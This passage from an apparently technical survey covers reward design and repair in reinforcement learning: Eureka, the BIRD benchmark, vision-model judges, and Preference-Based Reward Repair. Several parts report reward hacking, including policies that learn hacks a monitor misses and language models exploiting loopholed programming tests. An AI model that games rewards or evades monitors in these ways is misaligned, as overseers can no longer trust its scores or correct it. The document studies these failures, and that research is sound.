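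### Penalising only the hacks that a monitor detects

Adding a penalty for each known fault has a further risk. Ward, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalising the reward hacks a monitor detects can leave a model with hacks the monitor misses. A designer who checks the result with the same monitor could then wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

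Ward and colleagues therefore keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. When the monitor flags an answer, they confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their main experiment, this reduced reward hacking of all kinds to nearly zero, including kinds that the monitor could not detect.

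## Language models that rewrite robot rewards between training runs

Designers of robot rewards usually revise them by hand between training runs. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error.

They then studied what this does to a reward, using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. The designer's score is the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which the agent is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

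Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by the designer's score, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 when the discount factor went from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score was an average of only 10 runs, but 1,000 further runs confirmed the most extreme cases. One reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

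Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning then had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues could check 22 of them for overfitting, and 15 had dropped a reward that did better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The bar for overfitting was low, since a lead of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps per episode, was enough. But some losses were large. One expert gave up a reward that scored 138,092 under one algorithm for one that scored 1,031.

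Fifty-three percent of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy fails the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most had set each state's reward according to how good they thought that state was. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. An agent that sets off for food 9 steps away has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again, and it loses a point for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up over time.

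A reward that suits one learner is acceptable if that learner will use it, as in Sorg's optimal reward problem, but it misleads people who don't know which learner it suits. Knox and colleagues examined ten driving papers and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

### Eureka automates the editing

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the editing to GPT-4, a language model. Each search works as follows:

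1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy under each reward that runs without errors.
3. The task's own score, such as a success rate, determines which reward to keep.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward along with the values of each of its terms at intervals during training, and writes 16 revisions.

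The search runs for five rounds. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. When Ma and colleagues left out the record of individual reward terms, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%.

The revision prompt gives GPT-4 advice that a human tuner would recognise. GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop any reward term that hardly changes during training, and bring any term much larger than the others into a proper range.

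The model's reasons for an edit can be wrong. In one task, two simulated hands throw and catch an object. The human-written reward depended on the object's distance $d$ from its goal and its rotation error $\rho$. The record showed that the rotation error had stayed at about 2.2 radians throughout training. GPT-4 announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. Multiplied out, its edit was

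$$e^{-10d\,-\,0.2\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-12.5d\,-\,0.1\rho}$$

This edit halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. The search that included it still reached a success rate of 64%, compared with 33% for the human reward. The search keeps an edit when the policy trained with it scores well, whatever the reason for the edit, so the quality of the score matters a great deal.

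Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task score may not match what people want. When training a humanoid to run as fast as possible, they replaced the score with a person's written comments. The first reward produced forward squat jumps, the second a duck walk with a very low torso, and the third hopping on one foot. Each time, the person described the fault and asked for upright running. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting runner, which was slightly slower, to the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward.

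### Policies that carry over from one reward to the next

Methods such as PGRD and BiPaRS change the reward while a policy is learning from it. The policy therefore depends on every reward it has had so far, and the tuning rule has to rely on evaluations of a policy that hasn't finished learning. In Eureka, each policy starts from scratch and trains under one fixed reward. If two policies score differently, the cause is either the reward or chance, and the ordinary theory for fixed rewards applies. The drawback is that one search can require 80 complete training runs.

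Some successors save time by starting each new policy from the best one so far. One is RDA, the system described in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). For the policy, this is the same as a reward that changes partway through training. A good result therefore doesn't show that the latest reward could teach the task by itself, because the policy may have learned some of its behavior under an earlier reward. When Lee and colleagues added only this feature to Eureka, success on two test tasks rose from 50% to 55%.

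*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* describes a compromise in which policies in later rounds start from scratch but also learn from the recorded experience of the previous round's best agent. The final policy trains without those recordings, which gives the final reward a fair test.

### BIRD: the same loop with different settings

Researchers have published many variations on Eureka, each tested on its own tasks with its own language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, uses a benchmark called BIRD to compare them on equal terms. BIRD expresses 14 methods as different settings of one program.

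Its opening example is a robot arm that has to press a button. A language model wrote eight rewards, labelled A to H, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. Each was then used to train a policy for a million steps. The policy trained on A succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on H never succeeded. Following Eureka's method, the program kept A and gave the language model a record of how A's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model used it to revise A, and the next round started from the revision.

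BIRD compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, divided into four sets. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same learning algorithm within each set. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve, which keeps several separate groups of rewards and combines members within each group, scored highest on three sets, and RDA scored highest on the fourth. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The sixth method, CARD, trained only four policies per search. It did worse, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected with a tenth of the training.

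The team also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- ranking candidates by task success
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- showing it the last four turns of the search
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most training reward, instead of the last version

With 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about one apparent benefit, so one of the four may not be real.

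The record of individual reward terms is not on the list, although Eureka's results depended on it. The two studies used different tasks and different language models. A stronger model may need less help, but this is a guess because BIRD did not vary the model systematically.

Starting from RDA, the team tried 24 configurations on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U, a method that combines simple choices. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in the signal that ranks the candidates. The two methods came first and second overall, and kept those places when the team excluded every task it had used during development.

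### Later rounds mostly adjust weights

In BIRD's comparison, each extra round added less than the one before. The team's explanation is that most generated rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly change the weights. If so, the language model is doing the same job as earlier tuning rules, but using judgement instead of a formula. The generated rewards in the Gran Turismo study also differed mainly in their weights, which fits this explanation.

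Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, try to keep the search from getting stuck on small adjustments by asking for different kinds of revision separately. One kind changes only the weights, another adds or removes terms, and a third must produce a reward unlike those already tried. RF-Agent had no consistent advantage in BIRD's comparison of six methods.

The BIRD team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model never sees. Their measure ignores potential-based shaping, so a distance of 0 means two rewards have the same best policies. On the ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods had distances of about 0.2 and the fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. Rewards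 closer to the reference reward did not produce better policies, which fits Sorg's finding that a useful reward need not resemble the designer's score.

Feedback still matters on hard tasks. When the language model wrote all 16 candidate reward functions at once instead of revising them over several rounds, it got the worst results on three of the harder robot-arm tasks. On seven of the ten tasks, the choice made little difference.

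### Ranking by a benchmark score or by video

Eureka and similar methods rank candidate reward functions by a score that comes with the task. The BIRD team calls these methods supervised. Unsupervised methods don't use that score. RDA, for instance, uses a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, to judge from images how well the trained robot did the task.

Lee and colleagues designed RDA because a robot can complete a task in the wrong way. They instructed a humanoid to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. When trained with Eureka's rewards, the humanoid threw or kicked the package there. A success rate counts these behaviours the same as a gentle push.

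RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks, and the vision-language model scores each one from 0 to 1 and gives a reason. In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package, and the model gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the rear face. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's contact value is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of that reward.

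On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka's scored 0.47, while RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's. RDA's instruction-following score may be too high because GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, assigned it. RDA tunes its rewards using another such model's judgments, and the two models may miss the same errors.

A third option is to have the language model generate the score. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) describe such a system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. It derives its own performance measures from a written description of the task. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, and finding a good one took several runs. An error in the language model's interpretation of the task can affect both the reward and the measure meant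 to check it.

### How high-scoring robots looked to people

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion, meaning whether the robot did the task, and for most clips also naturalness, meaning whether it did the task in the way they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same clip, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

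| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation | 95% interval | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care of a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

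The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. In Assistax, the raters' assessments were more generous than the benchmark's, because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The benchmark's assessments were probably based on better information. In HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher. The robots received the reference reward for staying upright and moving forwards, but they did this in ways that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling.

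Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. These policies show that a robot could earn most of the reward without walking or crawling as a person would. They do not show that a higher reward made movement stranger, because almost every humanoid looked unnatural, with 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings being the lowest possible.

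The team considered whether reinforcement learning had just found odd solutions by chance. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much of the reference reward. This is strong evidence that the reference reward is hackable. The supervised methods also used it to choose winners on HumanoidBench, so nothing would have steered a better search away from such behaviour. Measuring average forward speed as well would help, because it is about zero for a robot that rocks in place.

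The most worrying case comes from Assistax, where a robot scratches an itch on a simulated patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences.

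Both raters belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study. On the clips they both rated, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness ratings at 0.54, so naturalness is partly a matter of taste. Only two tasks came from HumanoidBench. The problem is also less common elsewhere: 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings. These limits make the correlations less reliable, but they don't affect the two scripted policies or the measured force, which don't depend on the raters' judgment.

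Tests on physical robots can reveal faults that a simulator's score does not show. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that did not walk at all on real ground after training in simulation on a reward from Eureka. A successor, DrEureka, prompted the language model to write rewards for safe and stable motion, and the robot then walked at 1.21 metres per second.

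### How reliable are vision models as judges?

A vision-language model probably can't see contact force in a video if people can't. The BIRD team compared ratings from its judge, Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark scores. For poor policies, the judge's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as human ratings were. For high-scoring policies, the judge's average gap from the benchmark rose to about 0.42, while the human gap stayed near 0.23. Some disagreement is justified where the benchmark can be hacked, but the human raters saw the same kinds of behaviour and stayed closer to the benchmark. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less guidance as its policies improve.

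The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The human raters noticed the problem, and the team re-rendered those clips.

Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test of how well 13 vision-language systems detect failures in robot manipulation. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, so its detection rate was 0.54 higher than its false-alarm rate.

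The BIRD team recommends giving judges the measurements that a task depends on, such as speed. The Gran Turismo researchers had already found that this helps when they asked GPT-4.1 to pick the better of two racing agents. It agreed with human experts 63% of the time from video alone, 71% from recorded race data alone and 74% from both. The experts agreed with one another 79% of the time.

### A person in the loop

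The instruction in the Gran Turismo study was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. This is hard to reduce to a number, so the researchers had no score to optimise. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, five of these were used to train agents, and GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs to pick the best. A person then watched that agent and wrote comments for the next round.

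The researchers ran the whole search ten times. They disqualified any final agent that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five versions of GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that races better than top human players.

| Method | Agents within the limits | Agents better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
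| Five agents per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first and third rows differ only in who wrote the comments. A gap of 10 to 3 would seldom arise by chance, but the differences in the last column easily could. Without human comments, the generated rewards tended to get worse from round to round. A few comments per search were enough to keep the agents within the limits, but one of the researchers wrote them all, and a less expert commenter might not have done as well.

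The system also stored GPT-4.1's choices and discarded new rewards that disagreed with them before training agents on those rewards. This filter needed about 100 comparisons before it could predict which agents would win. Each search collected 10 per round, so the filter probably contributed little.

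## Repairing a faulty reward from human comparisons

In the Gran Turismo study, a person described an agent's faults in words and a language model rewrote the reward. People can also just watch two runs and choose the better one, leaving an algorithm to work out the correction. To test such an algorithm, researchers need tasks with a reward that they know to be wrong and a second reward that counts as the truth. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four: merging traffic on a highway, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards of three kinds:

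- **Misweighting:** the reward has the right terms but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- **Ontological errors:** the reward measures the wrong thing, such as the average speed of traffic instead of commuting time.
- **Scope errors:** the reward covers too small a part of the task, such as only the cars near the on-ramp.

Average speed, a seemingly fair measure of traffic flow, can reward a car for blocking the ramp. Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 40 drive at 30 and the average is 29.3, although the stopped car never arrives.

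The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable, and only one of those five was a misweighting. It did not fall in the other three misweighting cases. Four examples are too few to show that wrong weights are usually harmless, and the researchers chose how wrong to make them. But the other kinds of error limit what tuning weights can fix. If a pandemic reward has no term for the political cost of lockdowns, changing the weights on its other terms will not add one.

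### Sudden drops, and what later work adds

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of capability. For example, the car merged when the network was small but stopped on the ramp when it was larger, which raised the average speed and lengthened the average commute. A designer who tested only the small network would not have seen this problem.

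Those results date from January 2022 and come from small networks. According to a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), simplified objectives, unconstrained optimisation and fixed evaluation inevitably produce a tendency to exploit a flawed reward. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward need not cause any decline, for example when a grader scores every answer too high by the same amount.

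More capable models do not always exploit their rewards more. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though every model had some gap. The gap also includes ordinary programming mistakes, so stronger models may have smaller gaps partly because they write better programs.

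Training on a faulty reward seems to matter more directly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling that had received extra reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for the sibling, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review that declines to infer any general effect of model size from such comparisons. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming tests with deliberate loopholes. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, while the rate on sound tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell sharply to 12% late in training.

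### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill used three of the four tasks to test a method for correcting such rewards. They describe it in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first posted in October 2025, and call it Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It leaves the designer's reward as written and adds a correction $g$, a neural network that can raise or lower the reward for any move from one state to another:

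$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{designer}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Because $g$ is not limited to the designer's terms, it can make up for a missing term as well as a wrong weight. The method also needs a reference policy, some existing way of doing the task that may be mediocre. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward. In the first round, $g$ is zero.
2. Record several runs of this policy and several of the reference policy.
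3. Pair each run of one with each run of the other, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a new $g$ to all the choices collected so far.

The correction minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = -\sum_{D} \log P(\text{choice}) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{chosen}})^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a run, $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over that run, and $D$ is the set of all pairs. $D^+$ contains the pairs on which the designer's original reward agrees with the person, and $D^-$ contains the rest.

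The first part makes the corrected reward agree with people's choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one run over another is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first run's total reward minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The second part discourages any correction where the designer's reward already ranks a pair correctly. It assumes that a correct ranking comes from correct rewards.

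The third part applies when the designer's reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly. The algorithm could fix the ranking by raising the reward for the chosen run or lowering it for the rejected one, and the choice alone gives no reason to prefer either. Penalising corrections to the chosen run steers the algorithm towards lowering the reward for the rejected one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from setting the reward for some behaviour too high, as in the boat race that rewarded hitting the same targets repeatedly.

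### One comparison, worked through

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes that don't overlap. The designer's reward gives 10 points for an alley, 9 for a park and 4 for the main road (the numbers are invented). The alley's true value is far lower because it is lined with glass doors that the bumper never registers. The first policy takes the alley and the reference policy takes the main road. A person watches both and chooses the main road.

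Under the designer's reward, the model gives that choice a probability of only 0.25%. Suppose the correction has to put the main road 2 points ahead, which means changing the gap by 8 points. With $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, three ways of doing so compare as follows:

| Correction | Alley | Main road | Park | First part of loss | Third part of loss | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the alley by 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.13 | 0 | Park |
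| Move each by 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0.13 | 1.6 | Park |
| Raise the main road by 8 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 0.13 | 6.4 | Main road |

All three explain the person's choice equally well, but the last one teaches the robot to copy the reference policy, which never tries the park. Lowering the alley's reward removes the fault and leaves the designer's reward for the park unchanged. In the next round, the person compares the park with the main road and chooses the park. The designer's reward already ranked the park higher, so the second part of the loss keeps the correction for both routes near zero.

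The preference for lowering rewards would be a mistake if the designer's reward were too low somewhere, so its weight shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both $\lambda$s to 10 divided by the number of pairs in $D^+$. With 100 pairs the value is 0.1, and raising the main road's reward by 8 adds 6.4 to the loss. With 2,000 pairs the value is 0.005, and the same change adds 0.32. The first part of the loss is a sum that grows with every comparison, while the other two are averages, so people's choices increasingly outweigh the initial assumptions.

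Fading does not help with a route that the robot never takes, because the correction, like rubrics that grow during training, responds only to behaviour that somebody has seen. Suppose a canal path is the best route of all, but the designer's reward gives it only 5 points. Once the robot takes the park route and people prefer that to the main road, the comparisons give no reason to change the reward, so the robot never tries the canal path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a small example of this kind.

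### The experiments

The fourth task was a grid in which a robot was meant to water all the tomatoes. In the insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed the roles that Pan and colleagues had given the two rewards, so that the health reward represented the true aim and the cost reward was the faulty one.

| Task | Result of the designer's reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
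|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Cheap treatment and poor health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomatoes | The robot stands at a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

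The researchers compared PBRR with two methods that learn a reward from scratch and two that learn a correction to the designer's reward. One method of each type also kept the policy close to the reference policy. A fifth method left the faulty reward unchanged, collected no choices and only kept the policy close to the reference policy. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best settings for the three methods that kept the policy close, an advantage that PBRR did not have.

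After two rounds, PBRR did better than every other method on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on every task, and its policies were much better than the reference policies. With nine random seeds, its lead over each competitor was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic. This test is lenient because each round gives another chance to pass it, but no competitor was ever significantly ahead once comparisons had begun.

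The tomato grid shows how the other methods fail. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch reflected people's preference for runs that visit more tomatoes. But it rewarded every visit, including repeat visits, so the robot went back to one tomato over and over. The ordinary correction method compared only runs from the current policy with each other. All of these runs headed for the sprinkler, and people preferred those that watered more tomatoes on the way. The method therefore raised the reward for the part of the grid along the way, and the robot never went to the rest.

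Both of PBRR's main ideas contributed to its performance. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the second and third parts of the loss together, results became worse and less stable on every task. Removing only one of them hurt results only on the pandemic task, where the second part mattered more, and the insulin task, where the third part mattered more. When they gave the full loss to the other correction methods, those methods matched PBRR only on the traffic task.

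Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested rewards meant to break the assumption that the faulty reward is too generous. PBRR repaired a tomato reward that penalised three of the nine tomatoes, but needed more comparisons. In one round, it repaired a traffic reward that had no term for speed. A third test, on the pandemic task, used a penalty for critical cases that was 20 times too weak. PBRR repaired this misweighted reward without changing the weight. But a penalty that is too weak makes a reward too generous, so this test does not break the assumption as they intended. PBRR failed to reach good performance when the starting reward was a random neural network, so the designer's reward has to contain some useful information.

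A repaired reward can still have faults that appear only with longer training. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did well on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. When training continued well beyond the length used during the repair, performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but got worse on the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training for no longer than the length used during the repair.

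### What the theorems cover

PBRR has a bound on regret, meaning the total shortfall of the compared policies from the best possible one. The bound grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. The theorem assumes that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the features and weights have known limits. It also requires the algorithm to compare the two plausible policies about which it is most uncertain whenever comparing the current policy with the reference policy would be too uninformative. This step would let the algorithm try the canal path, but finding such a pair is impractical when the reward is a neural network. The main experiments leave the step out, so the bound does not cover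 the version of PBRR that produced the results above.

That version guarantees only that if the policy settles, it will be at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data and error-free choices. It also assumes that people judge a run by how far its actions fell short of the best available ones. In the experiments, the choices followed total reward instead, because the shortfall would have taken too much computation to calculate.

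### When real people make the choices

In the PBRR experiments, a program made the comparisons instead of people. It chose at random, with probabilities based on the true reward, so mistakes were common only when two runs were almost equally good. On the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the choices noisier. PBRR tolerated a slight increase in noise but did worse when they halved the effect of every difference in reward, which lowers a 90% chance of choosing correctly to 75%.

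The number of comparisons would also be a problem, since a person taking 30 seconds per choice would need 104 hours to make the 12,482 choices in two rounds of the pandemic task. A person could instead rank the runs, as each round has only 158 distinct ones. But each run would be hard to judge, because it has 192 steps with 312 numbers at each. An insulin run has up to 5,760 steps, though the researchers split it into three pieces to save memory.

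People who cannot see the fault are a more serious difficulty. Suppose they notice it in a share $p$ of comparisons and choose the reference run, and otherwise go by appearances and choose the faulty one. On the choices alone, the best-fitting lead for the reference run is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 0.9, the lead is 2.2 points. When $p$ is 0.6, the lead falls to 0.4, but the ranking is still right. When $p$ is 0.4, the lead is −0.4, and the reward ranks the faulty run higher no matter how many comparisons people make.

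The tomato task could produce this error. The sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so a person who saw the garden as the robot does would prefer runs that end at the sprinkler. That choice agrees with the designer's reward, so the pair goes into $D^+$ and the second part of the loss keeps the fault from being corrected. The simulated choices never contained this error because they came from the true reward. Real raters would sometimes have the same problem as those in the BIRD study, who often could not tell from the video whether a tool was touching the patient. To judge the traffic task, they would at least need to see the ramp.

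The closest competing method, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), does have a small test with people. It too adds a learned correction to a given reward, but it uses only the first part of the loss and no reference policy. Five volunteers made 400 choices between short clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than one whose reward came from the choices alone. The test was favourable, since anyone can see whether a window is open and the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide.

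Cao and colleagues separately tested how wrong answers from a simulated person affected learning on a button-pressing task. When 10% of the choices were wrong, the arm succeeded 98.8% of the time with a hand-written starting reward and 16.0% without one. When 15% were wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 2.3%. A reasonable starting reward evidently helps protect against random mistakes, but success still drops sharply as they become more common.

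### What each method requires

PBRR's main extra requirement is a reference policy. This proved easy to meet, because a randomly initialised policy worked about as well as the default ones in further tests. The reference policy needs to behave differently enough from the current policy to expose the current policy's faults. With a random reference policy, however, the result is guaranteed only to be no worse than random behaviour.

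Methods that don't change the reward depend much more on the quality of the reference policy. Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy, as the drift penalty does for language models. This method needs no human choices. But if the reference policy is poor, a tight limit on how far the trained policy can move from it keeps the trained policy poor too, while a loose limit lets it exploit the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead prepares the policy for a range of rewards that correlate with the designer's.

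Cao and colleagues' method needs no reference policy, but the designer's reward must lead the agent close enough to the task for the agent's own runs to be informative. Their reward did this, unlike the sprinkler reward.

Other methods ask people for more than a choice. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) let a person give feedback on whole runs between rounds of training and explain the reasons for it. Their method uses the explanations to extend each piece of feedback to further cases, so the person needs to give less of it. It corrected faulty rewards in three environments, but the person has to recognise and express what is wrong. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer expected to happen, and ask questions to find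 out what that was. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this requires knowing how the designer believes the task works. For instance, a designer who wrongly believes that cars on the ramp will always merge might think average speed is a good reward.

PBRR requires less work from people, but they have to see the faulty policy in action, and each round requires training a new policy. For insulin dosing or highway traffic, the policy has to run in a simulator, so people can correct only the faults that the simulator reproduces.
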